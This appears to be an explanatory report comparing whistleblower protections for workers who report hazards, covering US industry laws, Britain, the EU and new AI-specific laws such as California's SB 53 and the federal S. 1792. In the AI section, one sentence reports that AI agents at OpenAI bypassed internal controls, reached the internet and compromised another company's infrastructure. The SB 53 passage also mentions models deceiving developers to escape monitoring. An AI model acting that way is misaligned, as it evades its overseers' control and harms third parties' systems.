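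The cases' fame may also distort the retaliation figure, since retaliation makes a better news story. Only a fifth of the cases involved safety violations, and slightly more involved fraud. The 57 to 67 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of a track inspector's odds of being punished for reporting a broken rail.

The finding on motives is somewhat stronger. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case because whistleblowers have a reason to claim noble motives. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to receive large rewards and still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. If many workers already want to report a danger, a law can do a lot of good just by reducing the personal risk of reporting it.

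### Does safety improve?

No study appears to have measured whether the federal railway, nuclear or aviation whistleblower laws have reduced accidents. Such a study would be hard to do because each law applied to a whole industry at once, leaving no similar unprotected workers for comparison, and Congress usually passed it together with other safety rules. Reactor accidents and airline crashes are also so rare that a law could prevent one without a detectable change in the statistics.

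The public policy exception lets workers sue over a firing that violates public policy. The number of states whose courts recognised the exception rose from one in 1970 to 42 in 1990. It came to cover workers fired for whistleblowing or for claiming workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. *Legal Protection against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) compared changes in injury rates in states that had adopted the exception with changes over the same years in states that had not.

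In a working paper, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) estimated that adopting the exception cut workplace injury and illness rates by 11 to 13 percent. The fall began the year after adoption and lasted several years. The published version attributes 14 percent of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the exception. Recorded injury rates could instead have risen, because workers who feel safe claiming compensation might take less care and protected workers might report injuries they would once have hidden. If reporting did increase, the real fall in injuries may be larger than the estimate.

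Employers seem to have responded by making workplaces safer, since compliance with safety regulations also improved. The exception reduced injuries much more among unionised employers than among others. It had less effect in states with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. This may be because a legal right is more useful to workers who have somebody to explain it and help them use it.

Protections passed by state legislatures had weaker and less consistent effects than the ones courts created. Whistleblower statutes may have reduced injuries a little, but the result depended on how Johnson and colleagues did the calculation. Statutes against firing people for filing workers' compensation claims had no measurable effect. On average, employers faced smaller costs under these statutes than under the public policy exception, which lets a worker sue for punitive damages. Injuries fell more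 where a statute carried heavy penalties. That is discouraging for section 11(c), because workers cannot sue under it and the government seldom does.

Safety can suffer when immigration enforcement makes workers more afraid to complain. Secure Communities, a federal programme of local immigration enforcement, began in different counties at different times. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) found that after a county joined, workplaces with Hispanic workers had substantially fewer safety complaints and more injuries. Grittner and Johnson concluded that employers had most likely cut back on safety once they expected fewer complaints. In an earlier draft (2020), they reported that more dangerous workplaces generally produce more complaints, but fewer where a larger share of workers is Hispanic. A regulator that waits for complaints may therefore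 miss some of the most dangerous workplaces.

More recent work on free speech supports the same conclusion. Many states have passed laws that make it harder to silence critics with meritless lawsuits. In *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, Bozos and colleagues compared establishments of the same company in states with and without such laws. They found that injury rates fell where a state had adopted one, and fell further where the law was stronger.

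These studies are good evidence that workplaces become safer when workers can complain without fear, but they show less clearly how much of the benefit comes from whistleblowing. The public policy exception also protects compensation claims, which raise an employer's insurance premiums, so some of the improvement may have come from employers trying to avoid those costs. All three studies count injuries to workers, whereas Congress wrote the aviation and nuclear laws largely to protect passengers and people living near nuclear plants. A worker who might be hurt by a faulty machine has a personal reason to report it, but an engineer who finds a flaw in an aircraft may never fly on it, so the decision to report depends more on conscience and on the law.

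## How do other countries protect workers who report hazards?

British law would have protected the toy engineer who warned about poisonous paint in 2005, because it has covered reports of danger to health or safety in any industry since 1999. The European Union also has a general whistleblower law, but it covers only certain subjects. Separate EU rules apply to some industries, including aviation.

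### Britain's single law

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show a listed wrong, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty, damage to the environment, or danger to the health or safety of "any individual". The danger counts even if no one has broken a rule.

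In Britain, a train engineer, truck driver, pilot and bus driver who each noticed a worn brake would all have the same protection for telling a supervisor. Their belief would have to be reasonable, which is a stricter test than the honest-belief rule that some American courts apply to railway workers. Motive matters less, because Parliament dropped the requirement of good faith in 2013. A tribunal that finds bad faith can now only reduce the worker's compensation, by up to 25 percent.

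The worker has to show more as the information travels further from the employer.

| Who receives the report | What the worker must show |
|---|---|
| Employer | A reasonable belief that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a danger or another listed wrong |
| "Prescribed person", usually a regulator | The same, plus a reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and within that regulator's remit |
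| Anyone else, including the press | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, and that going public was reasonable. The worker must also have already told the employer or regulator, or have reasonably expected retaliation, or have expected a cover-up where no regulator is prescribed |
| Anyone else, if the problem is exceptionally serious | The same as for the press, but without having to meet any of the last three conditions |

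Suppose a technician at a chemical plant thinks a valve is about to fail. She is protected if she tells her manager, even if her evidence is fairly weak. If the manager does nothing, she can go to the local newspaper. A tribunal deciding whether she was protected would then consider how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing and what the company had done about her first report. If she thought the plant might explode that night, she could probably go to the newspaper without telling her manager first. In either case, she would lose her protection if she sold the story.

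The act also voids any contract term that bars a worker from making a protected disclosure. But it does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, so a British air marshal in Robert MacLean's position could lose if the leak broke an official secrecy law.

Under a separate rule for refusals to work, an employer may not punish a worker for leaving a workplace, or refusing to return to it, because of a danger that the worker reasonably believes is serious and imminent and could not reasonably have been expected to avert. Only employees had this right until May 31, 2021, when the *Employment Rights Act 1996 (Protection from Detriment in Health and Safety Cases)* order (2021) extended it to a wider class of workers, including many in casual and agency jobs. The signal worker caught on a mast in a thunderstorm could rely on this right without first asking the railway to fix the problem. Franklin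 Phillips, the miner who refused to work in coal dust, would still struggle to show that the danger was imminent, though his earlier complaints about the dust would qualify as disclosures.

### Seven days to save a job

British workers take retaliation claims to an employment tribunal. No agency investigates for them as OSHA does, so they have to gather the evidence themselves. A worker who is fired must also prove that the disclosure was the only or main reason. For lesser punishments, such as a demotion, the courts ask only whether the disclosure materially influenced the employer. A worker fired partly, but not mainly, for reporting a hazard could therefore win under AIR21 but lose in Britain.

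An employee can ask the tribunal for interim relief, which resembles the temporary reinstatement that American miners get. *Applications for interim relief* (Walker and Clarke, 2026), guidance from the presidents of the employment tribunals, states that the employee must apply within seven days of the dismissal taking effect, a deadline judges cannot extend. A judge then reads the main documents and hears short arguments by video, normally in no more than three hours and without witnesses. If the application succeeds, the employee returns to the old job or an equivalent one, or stays at home on full pay until the final hearing.

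Few applications succeed, because the employee must show a "pretty good chance" of winning, which the courts treat as closer to certainty than to probability. Walker and Clarke say that an employer with an apparently good reason for the dismissal will usually defeat an application unless the employee has clear evidence that the reason is false. An American miner only has to show that the complaint isn't frivolous, so a miner with a 60 percent chance of winning would probably receive wages during the case in the United States but not in Britain.

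The list of eligible dismissals in *Part X Unfair dismissal* of the act covers workers fired for protected disclosures or for their work as safety representatives, but not those fired for leaving a dangerous workplace. Someone who walks off an unsafe scaffold therefore qualifies only if they also reported the danger and can show that they were fired for the report.

Tribunals across Britain used to receive perhaps 20 applications a year in total under this procedure. Most tribunal offices now receive about 20 a month each, often written with the help of AI. Judges postpone other hearings to make room for them, so weak applications delay other workers' cases.

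### What critics want to change in Britain

The government commissioned Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study of the law. The researchers reviewed 67 publications and held 35 interviews and six focus groups in late 2023. Most of the whistleblowers they interviewed felt their employers had victimised them, and many found tribunals expensive, exhausting and weighted in favour of employers. Grant Thornton warns that its evidence over-represents bad experiences, because people whose employers quietly fixed a problem are hard to find. It reached no overall verdict on the law.

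Grant Thornton's findings about regulators depend less on who agreed to an interview. Prescribed persons can receive a disclosure but mostly have no power to protect the person who made it. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, confirms in *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers* that it has no enforcement role under the whistleblowing law. The NRC, by contrast, can punish retaliation itself. Grant Thornton also heard that technology, construction, retail and manufacturing have no specific prescribed person, and that workers in other sectors often can't tell which regulator to approach.

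About 4 percent of whistleblowing claims in Britain succeed at a tribunal, according to Paterson in *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, and a claimant's legal costs can reach tens or even hundreds of thousands of pounds. Like OSHA's success rates, the 4 percent figure cannot show whether claims fail because they are weak or because the law is. It also leaves out settlements, so it is not a sound basis for ranking Britain against the United States.

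In *Disclosure of Information* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the business minister Kate Dearden acknowledged that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended". Reform has been modest so far. Sexual harassment was added to the list of reportable wrongs in April 2026, and in October the deadline for most tribunal claims rose from three months to six. A bill by the MP Gareth Snell would have created an Office of the Whistleblower with power to direct investigations and order redress, but Parallel Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill 2024-26* lists it as no longer before Parliament.

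The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) opened a wider consultation, which runs from October 12, 2026, to January 8, 2027. Under the options summarised by the law firm Osborne Clarke, private employers with 50 or more staff, and all public employers, might have to maintain a reporting procedure and follow up disclosures, and workers who go to a regulator might no longer need to believe that their information is substantially true. The government is also asking whether the list of wrongs adequately covers risks from AI, and whether to extend the deadline for interim relief from seven days to 14.

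The longer deadline would help people who spend the first week after a dismissal looking for a lawyer. But it could also bring in more applications, and it wouldn't change the test that most applicants fail. A somewhat easier test would help more workers, if the tribunals had enough judges to apply it.

### The European Union's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires member states to have laws that protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including transport safety, product safety, nuclear safety, food and the environment. Lawmakers chose areas where they thought reports would improve enforcement, according to eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*. The protection also covers contractors, job applicants, former staff, and colleagues who help someone make a report.

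The directive mainly protects reports of violations, but it defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule while obeying its wording. EU product law also includes a general requirement that products be safe, so a toy engineer could usually describe poisonous paint as a breach. A worker who thinks a specific legal limit is too lax would find it harder to describe the hazard as a breach.

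In the European Union, companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, as must some smaller ones in finance and transport. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Each member state must also appoint outside authorities to receive reports, and workers can go to them without telling the employer first. A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, even for a report inside the company. Britain adds that condition only for reports to regulators and the wider public.

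A worker may go public if an authority fails to act in time. They may also do so immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or a cover-up. For example, a mechanic who learns that a ferry with a cracked hull is about to sail could go public without waiting three months for feedback.

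The directive's rule on proof favours workers more than AIR21 does. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and suffered harm afterwards, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had properly justified grounds. The worker in the earlier example, who was suspended over a late form, needed the supervisor's email to show that the hazard report had contributed to the suspension. Under the directive, the report and the suspension would be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. However, the directive does not require the employer's proof to be "clear and convincing", as AIR21 does, so an employer with a reasonable explanation may win more easily.

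The directive also forbids agreements that waive these rights, including arbitration clauses signed before a dispute, a protection that American nuclear workers don't have.

States have applied the directive unevenly. Most missed the main deadline of December 17, 2021, and the last passed their laws only in 2024. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay, and penalised four other states. The European Parliament's *Protection of persons reporting on breaches of Union law* describes the directive as setting common minimum standards, so the laws also differ in scope. Ireland's law, which is older than the directive and resembles Britain's, protects reports of danger to health or safety even if they have nothing to do with EU law. An engineer who made the same report in a state that did only the minimum might have no protection. Loughlin (2026),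 in *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views*, reports that Ireland is reviewing how well its system works.

### A duty to report in aviation

EU law often requires aviation workers to report hazards. *Regulation 376/2014*, which applies directly in every member state without a national law, covers events that endanger an aircraft or the people in it, or would do so if nobody corrected them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, and the people who design and build aircraft must report listed events within 72 hours, usually through their employer, who must then analyse them and pass them to the national authority. Staff can also voluntarily report anything else they see as a hazard. The pilot with the weakest claim in the American comparison, who was worried about a worn but legal brake, could use this voluntary route.

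The regulation rests on "just culture", the idea that people should not be punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience. Employers may not use a report to penalise the worker who made it or anyone else it mentions. The authorities generally may not prosecute an accidental violation they learned about only from the report, though national criminal law still applies. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. The British text of the relevant article, *Protection of the information source*, withholds protection for wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. It also requires each organisation to consult its staff representatives and write down how it will apply just culture.

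These protections bind employers, unlike the FAA's promise to American pilots who report to NASA. They also cover every airline, whereas American railways can decline to join the close-call system. The duty to report may also help a nervous mechanic, because it is easier to justify a report to a manager when the law requires it.

The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and found that people were filing more reports and more complete ones, but that organisations struggled to put just culture into practice. A legal duty to report would increase the numbers even if workers were still afraid, so the growth in reports doesn't show that they trust the protection.

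### General law or industry law?

A general law leaves fewer gaps. A quality manager at a British aircraft factory has had protection since 1999, while the American aviation law did not list aircraft manufacturers until 2020. The EU's list of subjects creates some gaps, but they are much smaller than those between American statutes.

Industry-specific laws are better at defining what to look for and who should act. The aviation regulation can specify which events a mechanic must report. Because the NRC already inspects nuclear plants, it can recognise when control room staff are afraid to raise concerns. Britain tries to get some of this expertise through its prescribed persons, which the National Law Review describes as industry-specific bodies. But most of them cannot punish retaliation. Three sectors account for 96 percent of all disclosures, and three of the bodies receive most of the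 disclosures in those sectors.

Many supposed advantages of industry-specific laws have little to do with the industry. Congress could give every American worker AIR21's burdens of proof, a 180-day deadline and a right to go to court. The EU has already put a strong rule on proof into a general law, and Section 11(c) is weak because of the procedure Congress gave it. The case for temporary reinstatement also applies outside mining, since a fired bus mechanic needs wages as much as a fired miner does.

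The two approaches can also work together. If an EU aviation rule covers some aspect of reporting, that rule applies, and the directive covers the rest. The drawback is that a worker may have to know which law covers a report, and British whistleblowers already struggle to find the right regulator. In a similar debate in Australia, an accounting body responded to a government review of tax and corporate whistleblowing by calling for a single authority (Tse, 2026, *Whistleblower protections need 'rethink' with greater incentives, support*).

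The strongest case for industry laws may be political, since Congress keeps passing them but has never lengthened the deadline in section 11(c). A narrow law still does some good when a legislature can't pass a broader one. But workers in the next new industry will have to wait for a law of their own, while a general law would protect them from their first day at work.

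## What protects AI workers now?

An engineer at an AI company can find a serious danger without finding anything illegal. No US federal law deals specifically with companies that build highly capable AI systems. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad rule that makes AI companies disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. In July 2026 OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. If a test had caught the same behaviour before the agents reached anyone else's systems, OpenAI might have had no clear duty to tell the public.

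A law that protects only reports of legal violations does little for an employee who learns of a danger that may not be illegal. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose own evaluators find that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks once a user gets past its safeguards. The evaluators expect the attacks to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal in 2025, so an employee fired for reporting it confidentially to a government agency might have had no remedy.

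Most major AI developers are in California, where the general whistleblower law is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It covers employees in every industry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign broad agreements not to disclose information about the company and never to criticise it, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told a Senate hearing that September that the agreement also required people to keep its existence secret.

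Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit terms. He expected to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce them and said former employees would keep their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold point out that this promise did not change the law, so another AI company could still propose similar terms. Even a contract that a court would refuse to enforce can keep people quiet, because few want to be the one to test it in court.

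In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

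### California's SB 53

California responded with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two frontier developers from public information in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. The number has probably grown since, as companies train bigger models.

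The law gives the most protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries from a loss of control over a model, harm from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

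It is uncertain how many people this definition covers. LawAI suggests it could include everyone who works on information security, since they help protect the weights, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Contractors have no protection under either reading, although AI companies often use them to search models for dangerous abilities. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are an employee.

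A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. The phrase closely resembles the threshold for federal employees, but SB 53 adds a second condition, that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

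- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very serious dangers. A model that might kill 50 people falls just short of the threshold. LawAI notes that a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents could also fall short, and that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, however large. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the test, but the harm from a new technology is hard to quantify.

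The protection for reporting violations may prove more useful. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because these duties are law, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of them. For example, if a software engineer with no safety role learns that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, the engineer can tell a supervisor or the state attorney general without estimating how many people the model might kill.

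Under SB 53, covered employees can make protected reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not protect disclosures to the press, even in an emergency. LawAI thinks "federal authority" might not include a member of Congress.

### Anonymous channels and court orders

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

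This is close to one of the requests in the 2024 letter, but it may not keep workers anonymous. If only a small safety team can use the channel, managers may be able to guess who wrote a report, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid them to try. Anyone with a good-faith belief can use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, so an employee could use it properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

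The procedure for retaliation claims is stronger. The worker can go straight to court, where the burdens of proof are the same as under AIR21, and can ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees, and must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. An appeal does not suspend the order. A worker reinstated this way would avoid the problem the two Exxon analysts faced, because the court could enforce its own order.

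The financial remedies are less clear. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects litigation over what workers can recover. LawAI is more confident that a worker who wins would receive damages. Luskin also notes that the law permits arbitration agreements, and few AI engineers would qualify for the exemption for transport workers.

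The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The state can seek up to $1 million for breaches of the main reporting duties, but any deterrent to retaliation will have to come mainly from workers' lawsuits. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from January 2027, which should give a first indication whether anyone is using the law.

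### The September amendments

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have protected far more people. An analysis published by the California Legislature describes a version that covered employees and contractors. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts also included board members and corporate officers, and the narrower definition of who is protected appeared between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed. In June, an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

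Several early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, said the change threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said a worker would need "a crystal ball" to know that a problem was serious enough to report.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, which worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers involving them in disputes. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

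Gandhi's concern is a good reason to limit whom workers can tell, which SB 53 already does. Reports go to authorities or to people inside the company, and the law exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The concern is a weaker reason to exclude a contractor who has run the safety tests and already knows the same secrets. LawAI better defends the narrow definition by arguing that people responsible for these risks are likely to make better-informed reports, though other people may also see the evidence.

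SB 53's clause on danger protects warnings about a foreseeable catastrophe before anyone is hurt, so the Public Press goes too far when it describes the law as protecting workers mainly after harm has occurred. Most of the critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but that list determines who counts as a covered employee. Wiener also overstated the law's novelty when he called it the first he knew of to protect reports about unsafe practices that may be legal, because the railway law already did so.

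*More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay, argues that SB 53's whistleblower provisions have "serious side-effects." It says such provisions are popular in AI bills because the leading companies themselves believe their work could be catastrophic. It also notes that California already had significant general protections. Those protections, however, did not cover reports of dangers that broke no rule.

### New York and Illinois

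New York's general law already covered those dangers. Section 740 of its Labor Law, which the state broadened in 2022, protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths, and it also covers former employees and individual contractors. Workers can report to a supervisor or to a public body, such as Congress, a regulator or the police. They generally have to make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or when the worker reasonably expects the supervisor to destroy evidence.

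A worker who suffers retaliation under section 740 has two years to sue and can ask for a jury trial. The court can order reinstatement, back pay and legal fees, and can add punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. These remedies are much clearer than California's.

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, adds no whistleblower protection of its own. The original proposal included a whistleblower section for employees and contractors, but the final version, signed on March 27, 2026, omits it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Cooley attributes the removal to the 2026 amendments, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) places it in an earlier round of changes. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, explained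 that the Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

Bores has a good point about retaliation, since section 740 covers more people and more dangers than SB 53 does. But New York workers do not get the anonymous internal channel that California requires. The RAISE Act will help them indirectly when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so employees will have more violations they can report under section 740.

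In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices (FingerLakes1.com, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Workers can report anonymously through her office's online portal. James named no company or investigation and created no new rights, but she told workers that her office wanted to hear from them. She can already act on violations of data-security, privacy and fraud laws, and she will be able to enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027.

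Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's definition of a covered employee, catastrophic-risk threshold and anonymous reporting channel. But it omits California's rules on burdens of proof, temporary court orders and legal fees, and expressly creates no private right to sue.

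Illinois's general Whistleblower Act will usually protect AI workers better than the section written for them in the state's new AI law, SB 315. The general act protects any employee who tells a supervisor or a government agency about a practice they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger". The danger does not have to meet the AI law's catastrophic-risk threshold, and the employee does not need a safety role. SB 315 also amends the general act to protect good-faith reports of violations of the AI law.

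SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from freedom of information requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a worker who wants confidentiality might not want to rely on that.

Congress is considering bills that could change or override some of these state laws.

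### The European Union's AI Act

The EU instead relies on its general whistleblower directive. Starting August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the act. Workers who make such reports, including contractors, gain all the directive's protections.

This protection covers reports of violations, but the AI Act makes failing to address many dangers a violation. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An employee who thinks a company has ignored a dangerous test result can therefore often report this as a breach of these duties, and the protection doesn't depend on a minimum number of deaths.

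The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions and updates without learning who they are. For about the first eight months, anonymity was the main protection for people who used the tool to report a breach of the AI Act, because they could rely on the directive only if their report also concerned an area it already covered, such as product safety.

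A worker in San Francisco can also use the tool, but would probably struggle to rely on the directive against an American employer. California law would normally govern a dismissal, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the people a covered employee may tell. The EU provision probably helps mainly people who work for AI companies in Europe.

### Reporting a dangerous test result

In Bullock and Arnold's example, the employee's legal protection depends heavily on where they work. In the table, the company is a large frontier developer, humans would direct the cyberattacks, and the employee expects tens of millions of dollars in damage but no mass casualties. The table covers the position from January 2027, when all these laws will be in force.

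| Worker | Reporting the danger itself | Reporting the false public statements |
|---|---|---|
| California safety evaluator | Probably no protection, because the danger falls below the catastrophic-risk threshold | Protected with reasonable cause to believe that the statements were illegal |
| California engineer without a safety role | No protection unless the engineer reasonably suspects a violation | The same as for the evaluator |
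| New York employee or contractor | Protected if they reasonably believe the danger is substantial and specific | Protected if they reasonably believe the statements were illegal |
| Illinois employee | Protected with a good-faith belief that the danger is substantial and specific | Protected with a good-faith belief that the statements were illegal |
| Employee in the EU | Protected with reasonable grounds to believe that the company breached its duties on systemic risk | Probably protected, if the statements breached the AI Act or consumer law |

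California has the most detailed whistleblower provisions for AI but the weakest protection for a worker who reports this danger. A California evaluator who learned of both the test and the false statements would be safer reporting the statements than the test. Checking whether the company had followed its published framework would also help, because any employee can report a breach of it as a violation.

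### What the companies promise

Some companies have made promises that go beyond the law. OpenAI published a policy in October 2024 that lets employees raise concerns through managers, the legal department or an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and a route for taking reports to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 does not protect public disclosures.

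AI companies have often kept their whistleblowing policies private, which has made it hard for outside reviewers to assess them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. The institute added that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed the company's exit agreements. Outsiders can see what a published policy covers but cannot tell from it whether managers follow it.

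OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code's safety chapter gives examples of a healthy approach to risk, including telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

A company can usually rewrite a voluntary policy, and an employee may find it hard to enforce one in court. SB 53 can give these promises more force. If a large developer includes a ban on retaliation in its published safety framework, it must comply, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million if it does not, a hundred times the ordinary fine for retaliation. But the law does not require frameworks to include such a ban, so a developer can avoid the larger penalty by leaving it out.

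### A disputed dismissal at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the vice-president who led its product policy team, which wrote rules for how people could use its products. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual conversations with ChatGPT, and had worried about its effects on users. According to the newspaper, OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at the company.

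The public accounts do not show who is right. A court would look at the evidence for the discrimination complaint, how OpenAI had treated similar complaints, and whether the people who made the decision knew about her objections. But if a California worker raised concerns like hers, a court might never consider those questions. A chatbot's effect on its users is very unlikely to meet SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold, so the worker would need reasonable cause to believe that the product broke some other law.

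## What would the proposed US federal AI bills change?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would let AI workers bring a federal retaliation claim even if the danger they reported broke no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. Two broader House AI proposals released that summer would both override some state AI laws. The draft Great American AI Act has a narrower whistleblower section, and the FRONTIER Act has none.

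The row over OpenAI's exit agreements helped convince lawmakers that existing law had gaps, according to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). The Office of Senator Coons (2025) gave the broader reason that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, researchers or the public do.

### Which reports S. 1792 protects

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill takes this threshold from the law for federal employees and adds national security. The worker needs a reasonable belief but, unlike under SB 53, does not have to predict a minimum number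 of deaths.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the protection for dangers the bill's defining feature. But the clause covers a failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. If a company fires an engineer the same day she finds a flaw and reports it to her manager, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond to anything. She could reply that allowing the flaw was already a failure. A court might well agree with her, but Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond to".

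An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology that matches or exceeds the state of the art. A worker who reports one does not have to show that it breaks a law or endangers the public. For example, a contractor could report that former employees can still download a leading model's weights.

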